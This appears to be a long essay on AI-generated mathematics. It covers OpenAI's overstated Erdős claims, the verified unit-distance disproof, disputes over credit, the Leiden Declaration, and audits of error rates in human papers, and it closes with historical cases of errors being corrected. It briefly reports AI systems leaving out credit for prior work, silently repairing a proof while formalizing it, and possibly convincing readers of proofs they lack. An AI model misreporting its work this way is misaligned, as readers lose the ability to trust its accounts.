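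The claim became stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes the first post as modest. Sellke then wrote, correctly, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

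Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). On his site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. For an obscure problem this is a fairly weak claim, because a solution can easily go unnoticed and the paper may never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini model later found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089.

OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

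None of the ten proofs in this announcement failed, but all ten claims of novelty were false, so the error rate was either zero or 100 percent depending on which errors we count. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have caught the false claims, because Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof regardless of who found it first. An engineer who needed one of the ten theorems could have used it safely. But the news was about what GPT-5 could do, and finding a published proof is a very different ability from inventing one.

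An accurate announcement would still have been worth making. By early 2026, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly through this kind of literature search.

In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) treated the false claim of novelty as an "embarrassing blunder" and a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting fuzzier. Olson also wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had supplied references, and people had described the solutions as new. The backlash therefore spread its own error by presenting a useful literature search as plagiarism.

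### The unit-distance conjecture

Seven months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a much stronger result and handled the announcement differently. It reported that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 (OpenAI, 2026). The conjecture concerns the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid with neighbouring points 1 apart is a good start. Two points are 5 apart if one lies 5 steps to the side of the other, or 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1. Each pair contains two points, so n points give roughly 6n pairs at distance 1, compared with about 2n in the original grid.

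Some distances give more pairs than 5. The number 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15²), so each point has 24 others at distance √325. Erdős chose the distance carefully and got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, C/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra part must shrink to zero for every arrangement of points.

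OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. It built grids in more and more dimensions from generalisations of the whole numbers, then projected them onto the plane. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

### Who checked it

OpenAI contacted outside mathematicians before it announced anything. Nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which came out with the announcement. It gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of the nine. Daniel Litt recounts that Sellke and Sawhney, who did the literature search in October, asked him to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and that he was soon convinced.

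Bloom wrote the section on the problem's history and importance. In April he had put the problem on a list of the "Top 10 Erdős Problems", partly to answer people who thought all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He now called the AI's original proof "completely valid" and confirmed that the model had solved a problem for which Erdős once offered $500. He was less surprised, though, once he learned that the result was a counterexample and that it generalised Erdős's own construction, and he expected some geometers to be disappointed by how little they learned about geometry from it.

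The nine authors may not all have checked the proof independently. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he lacked the background to assess the argument in detail, and commented on AI's abilities instead. Bloom, unlike Litt, doesn't describe checking the proof himself. But several of the others are number theorists who understood the argument well enough to simplify it. For instance, Sawin noticed that the model had used many prime numbers in a construction that needed only one.

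Readers had good reason to believe this group. Bloom had publicly corrected OpenAI in October, and he would have looked foolish if the proof had failed. The companion paper also contains sharp criticism of AI mathematics, which makes its praise more credible. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, pointed out that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She thought it would often be easier for AI to convince people that it had a proof than to produce a correct one.

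Wood also complained that the AI's paper failed to credit closely related earlier work. When a human author leaves out such a reference, colleagues assume the author didn't know about the work. That is much harder to assume about a model trained on a large part of the literature. The companion paper supplied the missing credit, and its abstract names three groups of mathematicians whose ideas the argument depends on.

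According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert had seen the original output of OpenAI's model, only an edited version of its reasoning. This doesn't weaken the proof, which anyone can read, but readers had to take OpenAI's word that the model had worked alone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* also cited Weil's deleted post from October as a reason to scrutinise the new claim.

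### Credit for the August results

In August, OpenAI published ten more results, this time with a Lean proof of each. It said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The Decoder reported that Bloom called the results "big news". It also dropped the words "on the main result" from OpenAI's claim and reported that mathematicians had made no progress at all.

Specialists soon objected to how OpenAI had treated earlier work on two of the results, one of which was the improved limit on sphere packing. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. Miller called this systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

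The other result concerns the group that finite permutations can't approximate. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by it until he and some colleagues traced its key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. He argued from this that human mathematicians had not been stuck. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still described the new argument as "creative and at the same time elementary".

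Miller and Fournier-Facio disagree about who was at fault. Miller thinks that OpenAI deliberately ignored earlier work. Fournier-Facio thinks that the company's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and blames a "big PR machine" that doesn't care about being fully accurate. On the group theory result, at least, Fournier-Facio's explanation fits the evidence better, because the mathematicians tried in the paper to credit work that the announcement didn't mention. If he is right, the same thing had happened in October, when Weil's post didn't keep Sellke's accurate wording.

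OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It promised small updates to the paper that week and changed the wording of the announcement. But its promise about correctness didn't address the two critics' complaint, which was about credit.

A more serious dispute followed in September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof amid questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) described the underlying issue as whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI disputes the account of the mathematician who made the accusations, and the news site TNW found no independent account of the private conversations. Even if the accusations are wrong, OpenAI was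 asking people to trust its word about credit only a month after it had to correct an announcement on the same subject.

### The Leiden Declaration

In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, mathematicians set out what they expected of such announcements. The declaration grew out of a workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, in September 2025, a month before Weil's post. Sixteen of the roughly sixty participants wrote it and published it on 2 June 2026, two weeks after the unit-distance announcement.

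The declaration also objects that AI companies publicise results before anyone can evaluate them, often in a press release or blog post with no research paper. The reports that follow tend to exaggerate what the AI did and understate the human work behind it. They also treat success on particular mathematical problems as a measure of how well a commercial product reasons in general. The declaration therefore calls on mathematical organisations to demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, with press releases only as a supplement.

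The Leiden Declaration had more than 130 signatories when it came out, according to Gizmodo, and its *Signatories* page later listed 4,443. They range from PhD students to full professors, and some work in other fields. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) lists the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, a former Dutch science minister, among the declaration's supporters and reports that *Nature* endorsed it in an editorial.

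One of the sixteen, Rodrigo Ochigame, said in the press release (reproduced on the blog siliconreckoner, 2026) that the unit-distance result raised deep worries about closed access, inadequate attribution and a lack of transparency about methods, but he did not say that the proof was wrong.

Gowers attended the workshop but didn't sign the Leiden Declaration. In July, he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that hype was less serious than some of the other problems because plenty of people were willing to correct it in public. He also rejected the demand for peer-reviewed publication. He argued that mathematicians already share almost all their work as preprints, and that it would be a good thing if a flood of AI-generated papers made the journal system unsustainable.

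The unit-distance result supports Gowers on peer review. Outside experts checked the proof and published a better version within about two weeks of the model producing the original, whereas a journal would probably have taken more than a year.

His point about hype is weaker. Bloom could refute Weil's claim almost immediately because he ran the list and knew what "open" meant on it. In August, specialists needed several days to find the problems with credit in a paper of nearly 250 pages. A minor result in a batch of hundreds may have no reader who knows the earlier literature well enough to object. Even a quick correction doesn't reach everyone, and volunteers have to make it.

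profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, a newsletter post by the mathematics professor David Bachman, objects that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. Bachman agrees that AI developers must fix missing citations. But mathematicians normally cite only the work they use directly, not the work behind that. As AI-generated proofs come to rely on other AI-generated proofs, the human contributions will disappear from view even if every citation is correct. Bachman thinks that this loss of credit may be the price of faster progress.

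Other critics wanted the declaration to go further.

### What the checking repaired

OpenAI regained trust in its proofs. Seven months after Bloom accused its staff of misrepresentation, he vouched in print for one of its results, and nobody had to take the company's word that the argument was valid. The Lean proofs in August further reduced the need to take its word.

OpenAI did not regain the same trust in its descriptions of its results. Neither Lean nor a referee who checks only the argument can confirm that a problem has seen no progress for ten years. Someone has to search the literature and ask the people who work on the problem. In September, AGMAI asked AI companies to do such a search before releasing results, and OpenAI responded in October by promising better citations in future releases. This weakness is strange because OpenAI's model had proved very good at finding forgotten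 papers a year earlier.

The checking that worked in May would be hard to repeat for a large batch. Nine mathematicians contributed to the paper on a single result, so checking the 372 result families of October 2026 the same way would take more than 3,300 such contributions. Victor Wang, another of the nine, noted that the checking went fairly smoothly because the final argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

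More careful wording would take much less effort. Bloom's definition of "open" is a good model because it refers to what one person knows. If Weil had written that GPT-5 had found solutions Bloom didn't know about, the post would have been true.

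## How often mathematicians' own papers are wrong

Whether ten percent is a bad error rate depends partly on how often mathematicians make mistakes themselves. Until recently almost nobody had tried to count. AI systems can now search thousands of papers for mistakes, and several people tried this in 2025 and 2026. Their results, together with one older count done by hand, range from under 2 percent of papers to about a third, largely because people counted different things.

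### Searching arXiv for counterexamples

The most useful count comes from MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich and one of ProofCouncil's developers, summarised it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and four colleagues took 793 arXiv papers from January 2025 to September 2026. They had the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of each paper and look for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, each counterexample went into one of three classes:

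- *Edge*: the author's intention is clear, but the theorem has a gap if you read it literally. "Every positive whole number has a prime factor" fails for 1, and any reader can see that the author meant numbers above 1.
- *Minor*: the error has a simple repair. "The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 12" fails for 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, but it is true with 6 in place of 12.
- *Major*: a central claim needs reworking. "n² + n + 41 is always prime" holds for every n from 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where the value is 41 × 41. No small change will rescue it.

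| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% (234 papers) | 60.58% (83) |
| Edge | 27.90% (183) | 21.90% (30) |
| Minor | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| Major | 5.95% (39) | 1.46% (2) |

The model flagged the main theorem as literally false in almost two thirds of the earlier papers, but most of these problems were trivial or easy to fix.

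A search for counterexamples can't find a bad proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. It also misses false theorems that the model can't refute. But some of the 39 major errors may be false alarms, for instance if the model misread a definition, and Gehrunger's summary doesn't mention asking the authors about them.

These two kinds of mistake could change the figure a lot. Suppose 80 percent of the major errors the model reports are real, but it detects only half of the papers with a false central claim. The true share would then be 5.95 × 0.8 / 0.5, about 9.5 percent. If it detects nearly all of them, the share would be below 5 percent.

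### Why the rate fell

The 137 papers had only two major errors, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a drop this large would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But with so few errors, the new rate could still be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent. The fall in minor errors is more convincing, with 22 papers affected compared with about 42 expected at the earlier rate.

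Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check on their drafts and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this. The sizes of the declines also fit this explanation. The share of papers with major errors fell by three quarters, the share with minor errors by about half, and the share with edge-case errors by only a fifth. An author who gets a list of objections from an AI system will fix a false main theorem but may not bother to add a missing condition such as "for n above 1".

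Acknowledged AI use can't easily explain the whole drop, though. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged using AI. If a quarter of papers had no major errors and the rest had them as often as before, the rate would fall only to about 4.5 percent. For it to fall to 1.46 percent, authors would have to catch about three quarters of the major errors. Either many authors check their drafts with AI without saying so, or chance exaggerated the drop. Not everyone is checking this way, since two readers replied to Gehrunger that mathematicians shouldn't use these companies' models at all.

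Gehrunger also suggests a less comforting explanation, which is that more of the recent work is partly AI-generated and models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-generated arguments. A model that missed a counterexample while writing a paper could easily miss it again while checking.

Even if authors' AI checks explain the whole drop, papers may not have become four times as reliable. An author who checks a draft with a model similar to GPT-6.1 Sol will remove mainly the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol can find. Other errors stay in the paper, and the study doesn't count them. To find out how much the checks help, human experts would have to read drafts from before and after the checks.

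### Other audits by AI

In a similar but smaller test, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

One was in his own 2023 paper in the journal *Semigroup Forum*. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain sets, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. The AI found counterexamples to the stated theorems in some of the other papers.

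If "a few dozen" means between 25 and 50, five papers are 10 to 20 percent. But this share includes any real mistake the AI found, and at least one of the five was probably repairable. The sample also wasn't random, because Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether the calculation in his own paper was right. The lack of false alarms is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if 45 percent of the AI's flags were wrong, it would get five right in a row about 5 percent of the time. He points out that he doesn't know how many mistakes it missed.

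A much larger audit is less informative. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reports running an automated referee over tens of thousands of arXiv papers. The referee flagged errors in 11.4 percent of papers on dynamical systems, 9.6 percent in numerical analysis and 3.6 percent in geometric topology. These figures don't establish that human mathematicians also have an error rate of about ten percent, because Rivin reports no systematic check of the verdicts by people. The paper also gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1 percent in some places and zero in others. For four of seven papers by Leonhard Euler that the referee marked as faulty, it judged its own attempt to be wrong too.

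In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a collection of papers that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a news item by miho on a Czech technology site, puts the total at 25,031 works, mostly from 2021 to 2026. The AI reported refuting main results in about 4 percent of them and finding smaller problems in 75 percent. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) puts the number of works with refuted results at 1,109. That is 4.4 percent of miho's total, or 4.0 percent of the total of 27,939 papers cited in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026).

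These refutations are Lean proofs, so the AI can't have made a calculation error, but it could still have refuted the wrong statement. Google DeepMind warns on the website for the collection, *Formal Papers*, that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers. An author may have left an assumption unstated because every specialist would make it, or the AI may have used an outdated version of the paper. DeepMind also added some known theorems as axioms because nobody had proved them in Lean yet. If the AI misstated one of those, Lean could accept a refutation of a correct result.

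The problems in the flagged papers also vary in severity. 新智元 describes a paper on Bayesian learning that assumed a certain quantity always reaches its minimum. It says the AI gave a counterexample, a curve that approaches zero without ever touching it, then added the missing condition and repaired the theorems. The error in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* looks more serious. The paper claimed that certain averages approach 1, but in the AI's example their real part stays at one half. miho reports that the AI offered a way around this problem but found others it couldn't fix.

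DeepMind had not contacted the papers' authors, but at least one, Noam Zeilberger (2026), has responded. He confirmed that the proof of a lemma in one of his papers had a faulty step and that the AI had supplied an easy fix. Both the mistake and the correct argument were obvious to him in hindsight. He guessed that the referees had read the passage a bit too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true.

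That error doesn't belong in the 4 percent, because the lemma was true and only its proof was wrong. Unlike a search for counterexamples, formalization can find mistakes like this. But the study of GPT-6 Astra showed that an AI system can silently repair a proof while translating it, so formalization will miss some of these mistakes.

### One careful reader

The best evidence about bad proofs comes from 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews papers after journals have published them. Most of its reviewers don't check every detail, but Bergman read carefully. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) used these reviews to count the papers with a serious error, meaning an incorrect statement that the author believed and couldn't easily correct. He found 28, a third of the total. In 11 of them, or 13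 percent of all 84 papers, a stated result was wrong.

In Bergman's first 51 reviews, eight papers contained incorrect results, and two of those were wrong because they relied on other papers in which he had found errors.

Bergman reviewed papers in his own specialty, mostly ring theory, and they were not a random sample. Lamport also had to judge from the reviews what each author had believed. When he repeated the exercise about 25 years later, he couldn't decide how to classify one paper, so he chose the classification that made the total match his earlier one. He invited others to classify the reviews independently.

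Published corrections give a much lower count. The only other data Lamport could find came from Joseph Grcar's 2013 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Grcar counted the papers for which journals had published a correction, and acknowledged that authors and journals report few errors that way. Such a count depends more on how willing people are to publish corrections than on how often they are wrong.

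### Which human figure to compare

The ten percent assumed for AI manuscripts refers to fatal errors, and none of the human figures measures exactly those.

| Count | What it measures | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehrunger, before August 2026 | Preprints with a false central claim | 6% | Misses bad proofs of true theorems |
| Gehrunger, August and September 2026 | The same | 1.5% | Only two papers |
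| Castillo-Ramirez | Published papers with any real mistake the AI flagged | Roughly 10–20% | Tiny sample, chosen by interest |
| Google DeepMind | Papers and preprints with a "refuted" main result | About 4% | The AI may have mistranslated the claim |
| Lamport, incorrect results | Published papers with a false result | 13% | One reader, one field |
| Lamport, all serious errors | Published papers with a false result or a bad proof | 33% | The same, and some proofs may be repairable |

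Gehrunger's major errors are the closest match, because a false central claim can't have a valid proof. But they leave out true theorems with bad proofs, which were more common in Bergman's reviews, where 17 of the 28 papers with serious errors had no incorrect result. If the same ratio held on arXiv, a 6 percent rate of false central claims would mean that about 15 percent of papers had a serious error of either kind. This is a very rough estimate, because it combines preprints in many fields with published papers in one field. Still, it suggests that a ten percent rate of fatal errors would not be far from the rate already present in mathematicians' own papers.

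The error rate for an AI release is a share of results, so comparing it with a share of papers can make human authors look less reliable than they are. A paper with three main theorems, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being false, has a 5.9 percent chance of containing a false one. Gehrunger's 6 percent of papers could therefore correspond to only about 2 percent of theorems.

Other comparisons are unfair. The three withdrawn manuscripts that Retraction Watch reported are 0.4 percent of OpenAI's release, but that figure isn't comparable to Bergman's 33 percent. Withdrawals are more like Grcar's published corrections, and both leave out errors that nobody has found or admitted. It would be just as misleading to excuse a ten percent rate of fatal errors because 30 percent of arXiv papers have minor ones. First Proof's rates of 30 to 50 percent aren't comparable either, because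 the organisers picked problems that AI systems found hard.

A fairer test would run the same check on both kinds of paper. Someone could give GPT-6.1 Sol the roughly 419 OpenAI manuscripts that have no Lean proofs and sort the counterexamples it finds into Gehrunger's three classes. The model might miss some errors because another OpenAI model made them, so human experts would have to read a random sample too.

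The standard is also rising. If authors can reduce their rate of major errors to 1.5 percent by running a check before they post, a company that releases hundreds of manuscripts should be able to do the same. Ten percent would then be a poor result, even if human-written papers in 2025 were no better.

### Equal rates, unequal trust

Even if AI manuscripts and human papers had the same rate of fatal errors, readers could still have good reasons to trust the human papers more.

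DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, which takes scarce human attention. They call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and expect that large numbers of unexamined manuscripts will leave readers unable to tell good results from bad.

Human mathematicians produce far more papers than OpenAI did, and more errors in total. DeepMind's collection includes 5,483 papers from 2026 alone, and at a 6 percent error rate about 330 of those would have a false central claim. But those papers have thousands of authors, and for nearly every paper there is someone who has already spent a lot of time on it. OpenAI's manuscripts gave mathematicians more to read but did not increase the number of readers. This is a real burden, although nobody has to read a manuscript until they need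 its result.

A human author can also answer questions. Castillo-Ramirez's co-author already knew about the mistake in Theorem 17, and Zeilberger could see at once that the AI's objection was right. Someone who finds a gap in an AI manuscript can ask a model to fill it. The model will probably reply faster than any author would, but its reply is another AI-generated argument that has to be checked.

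Errors in human papers may also be easier to recognise, because mathematicians have dealt with human mistakes throughout their careers and with AI mistakes for only a year or two. Jim Portegies told Vels that there is a strong temptation to trust a well-formulated text, and First Proof's referees found that AI systems could write the easy parts carefully and still get the hard part wrong. But human errors also get past referees, as Zeilberger's did.

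Perhaps the most important difference between human and AI papers is how much reason readers have to believe a theorem after its proof fails. In most of the papers where Bergman found a serious error, he reported no false result. Human authors often have reasons to believe a theorem besides the written proof, such as examples they have worked out or a similar theorem in a neighbouring field, so a colleague who finds a gap can reasonably hope to fix it. There may be equally good evidence for an AI system's claim, but readers can't tell without a record of how the system reached it. Nobody has yet counted how many theorems with failed AI proofs turn out to be true. A ten percent error rate would do much less damage if most of them are true than if most are false.

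## How mathematics corrects itself: three cases

Mathematicians published false theorems long before AI systems did, and the damage depended largely on what happened after someone noticed. The errors in the three cases below took between six years and several decades to put right. One affected only two papers, while a long series of others made a whole field lose its credibility.

### Ways to correct a paper

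An author who finds a mistake in an arXiv preprint can post a corrected version or withdraw the paper. arXiv keeps the earlier versions either way, so readers can still see the original claim.

Once a journal has published the paper, the usual remedy is an erratum. *Correcting the Literature*, a guide from the physics publisher AIP Publishing, limits errata to errors that affect a paper's scientific integrity or its indexed details, such as the title. A retraction is more drastic, because the journal tells readers not to rely on the paper at all. Editors decide whether to retract a paper, and they may do so for misconduct or an honest mistake (Heibi and Peroni, 2023, *Retractions in Arts and Humanities*).

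Readers can also warn one another without help from the author or the journal. A reviewer for *Mathematical Reviews* can describe a paper's error in the review, as Bergman often did. The website *Errata for ring theory literature* lists mistaken claims and serious gaps, and anyone can suggest an addition.

| Procedure | Who can start it | What stays on record |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a preprint | The authors | Every version |
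| Withdrawal of a preprint | Usually the authors | The earlier versions and a notice |
| Erratum | Usually the authors, with the editors' agreement | The original paper and a separate notice |
| Retraction | The editors, often after a complaint or at the authors' request | Usually the paper, marked as retracted, and a notice |
| Note in a review database | A reviewer | The review, next to the paper's entry |
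| Word of mouth | Anyone | Nothing |

Mathematicians rely heavily on the last of these. Castillo-Ramirez writes that journals rarely publish corrections, and that experts know about many mistakes that nobody has written down. This works reasonably well for people who go to the right conferences, but everyone else sees only the uncorrected paper.

Reporting an error can also be unpleasant. Cain (2007), in *Reliable Research Literature*, complained that some well-regarded journals ignore reports of serious errors or even obstruct their correction. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* expresses the fear that readers who find mistakes become outcasts, because colleagues think these readers are attacking the reputations of authors and journals. Neither source gives figures, so the problem may be rarer than they suggest.

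### How often journals retract mathematics

Retractions are rare in mathematics. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, counted more than 49,000 retracted papers among nearly 42 million from 2000 to 2024, or about 12 per 10,000. The rate ranged from 3.5 per 10,000 in physics to 34 in electrical engineering and computer science. Mathematics was below average, so its rate must be between 3.5 and 12, although some narrow mathematical topics were far above average. Grieneisen and Zhang (2012) found a similar pattern in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, which covered 4,449 retractions from 1928 to 2011. Medicine, the life sciences and chemistry had more than their share of retractions, while mathematics did not.

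*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of mathematics papers that journals eventually retract doubled about every 6 years between 1992 and 2021. For science as a whole it doubled every 5.6 years, and for computer science every 2.8. In the last decade of the data, retractions typically came about two years after publication.

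These rates are far lower than the error rate in Gehrunger's study, where an AI model reported that the central claim was false in about 6 percent of preprints, or 600 per 10,000. If published papers have a similar error rate, journals retract at most one in fifty of those with a false central claim.

The true figure is probably much lower, because journals often retract mathematics papers for reasons that have nothing to do with false theorems. Retraction Watch reported one case in *Math journal retracts entire issue following peer-review problems*, part of a series that also covers plagiarism and a financial mathematics paper "identical" to another. A working group set up by two international mathematical unions produced *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025), which covers problems such as attempts to game citation statistics. Across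 all fields, Grieneisen and Zhang found that 47 percent of retractions involved allegations of publishing misconduct and 42 percent involved questionable data or interpretations. A low retraction rate is therefore very weak evidence that a field's theorems are true.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

In November 1994, participants in an online discussion argued about whether a false theorem had ever seriously damaged mathematics. One pointed out that several famous faulty proofs had turned out to have true conclusions. Another suspected that people forget the false proofs of false theorems. David Mumford (1994), in *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, replied that whole schools of mathematicians had gone wrong, and that the best-known example was an Italian school.

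The Italian school studied shapes defined by polynomial equations. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) dates the school from 1860, when Luigi Cremona obtained a chair in Bologna, to 1961, when Francesco Severi died. Its leading members were Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Severi. They worked mainly on surfaces, which are hard to picture because in this setting they have four real dimensions.

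The Italian algebraic geometers relied on intuition to a degree that would startle most mathematicians today. In 1928 Castelnuovo called geometric intuition "the tenuous flame that can guide us in the dark forest". De Toffoli and Fontanari's *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022) describes how they guessed at properties of the surfaces they knew, tested their guesses on new examples, and looked for a logical justification only at the end. This approach was extremely productive for about fifty years.

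One theorem gave the Italian algebraic geometers particular trouble. They called it the Fundamental Theorem because it was so central to their work. Every surface has a whole number called its irregularity. The theorem is that this number equals the number of independent ways curves on the surface can vary, leaving aside the simplest kind of variation. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi published another in 1905. Mathematicians accepted both until 1921, when Severi noticed that the two proofs had the same gap.

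Mumford (2011) explains in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* that Enriques correctly found enough curves "infinitely close" to a given one, but did not show that they belonged to real families of curves. A similar gap can appear in a much simpler problem, solving x² = 0. If x is tiny, x² is so much smaller that we might ignore it, and then every tiny x looks like a solution, even though the only solution is 0.

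The theorem was still true. Henri Poincaré had proved it in 1910 using analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus. The Italians wanted a proof that used their own geometric methods, and kept announcing new ones. Beniamino Segre, a former student of Severi's, published one in 1938 that couldn't be fixed. Enriques and Severi each published another in 1942, in the same journal, and both were wrong. Three years later, Enriques admitted in a letter that his own proof was wrong, and wrote that Severi's had seemed "obscure to me and therefore dubious". In 1947 Severi announced another proof, which seems to have rested on an assumption he couldn't justify.

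Enriques openly acknowledged that some of his proofs didn't cover every case, and Mumford knew of no false result that Enriques had published. Severi, by contrast, increasingly presented guesses as established facts. He was the only mathematician in Italy's national academy and president for life of the mathematical institute he had founded in 1939. De Toffoli and Fontanari think these positions allowed him to impose dubious results on his colleagues. Mumford calls him a fascist with a dictatorial temperament and describes his books of the 1930s and 1940s as "full of garbage". He writes that the rest of the world no longer knew what the Italians had and hadn't proved.

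Specialists could sometimes tell that a paper was wrong. Another of Mumford's 1994 messages concerns a paper by Morin about cubic fourfolds, which are four-dimensional shapes defined by an equation of degree three. Morin claimed that all the smooth ones are rational, which means roughly that a few freely chosen numbers can describe almost every point. Two experts realised immediately that the paper had to be wrong, and a student of one of them found the error. A mathematician from another field who wanted to use Morin's theorem would have lacked the instinct to doubt it.

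Rebuilding the subject took decades. In a 1935 book, Oscar Zariski reviewed the theory of surfaces and recorded which proofs were complete. He and André Weil then gave algebraic geometry new foundations in the 1940s and 1950s, and Jean-Pierre Serre and Alexander Grothendieck developed them much further. The first purely algebraic proof of the Fundamental Theorem came only around 1960, more than fifty years after Enriques's first attempt. By then the Italian methods had lost their authority. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1954, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi so often that he couldn't finish his talk.

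Nobody seems to have counted how many of the school's theorems survived, but many important ones did. Mumford considers its theory of surfaces sound. *Italian school of algebraic geometry and rigorous proofs*, an online forum question, mentions the classification of surfaces, which Igor Shafarevich's seminar later proved. Some of the intuitive arguments translated almost directly into modern proofs, while others needed essentially new ideas. Enriques's reputation recovered too. Mumford had long assumed that the Italians were hopelessly stuck on the Fundamental Theorem, but in 2011 he credited Enriques with a nearly complete proof and called him a visionary. He thought Severi's intuition was sometimes quite wrong, though.

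The Italians might have discovered much less if they had been more careful. Brigaglia's *The Creation and Persistence of National Schools* begins with a 1946 passage in which Weil argues that strict rigour can do great harm while mathematicians are opening up new territory. Weil had a point, but mathematicians can still tell readers which parts are guesses. Castelnuovo did this in 1889, when he solved a difficult problem using a principle he said was unproved. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used the Italian school as a cautionary tale and wanted all speculative mathematics to be labelled in this way. If Severi had followed Castelnuovo's example, outsiders could have used his theorems without relying on his conjectures.

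### Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem

Vladimir Voevodsky was an undergraduate when he and Mikhail Kapranov wrote the paper, according to *In Memoriam* (2018). It appeared in 1991, although Voevodsky later gave the date as 1989. They claimed to prove an idea of Grothendieck's about recovering the essential shape of an object from an algebraic record called an ∞-groupoid. The record lists the object's points, the paths between them, the ways to deform one path into another, the ways to deform those deformations, and so on.

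Kapranov and Voevodsky's groupoids were too strict. Suppose you walk along three paths, a, b and c, and whenever you join two walks you give each half of the total time. If you join a to b and then add c, you spend a quarter of the time on a, a quarter on b and half on c. If you join b to c first, you spend half on a and a quarter on each of the others. The route is the same but the timing differs. A strict groupoid treats the two walks as equal, whereas a looser one records how to turn one into the other. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint arguing that strict groupoids lose essential information and so can't fully describe even an ordinary sphere.

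Simpson was right, but Voevodsky remained "sure that we were right until the Fall of 2013". He and Kapranov had considered a similar objection themselves and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky later called the situation outrageous and gave two reasons why it had lasted so long. Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't find the mistake in the original proof, so it wasn't clear which of the two papers was wrong. And Kapranov and Voevodsky both had strong reputations by 1998, so nobody came forward to challenge them.

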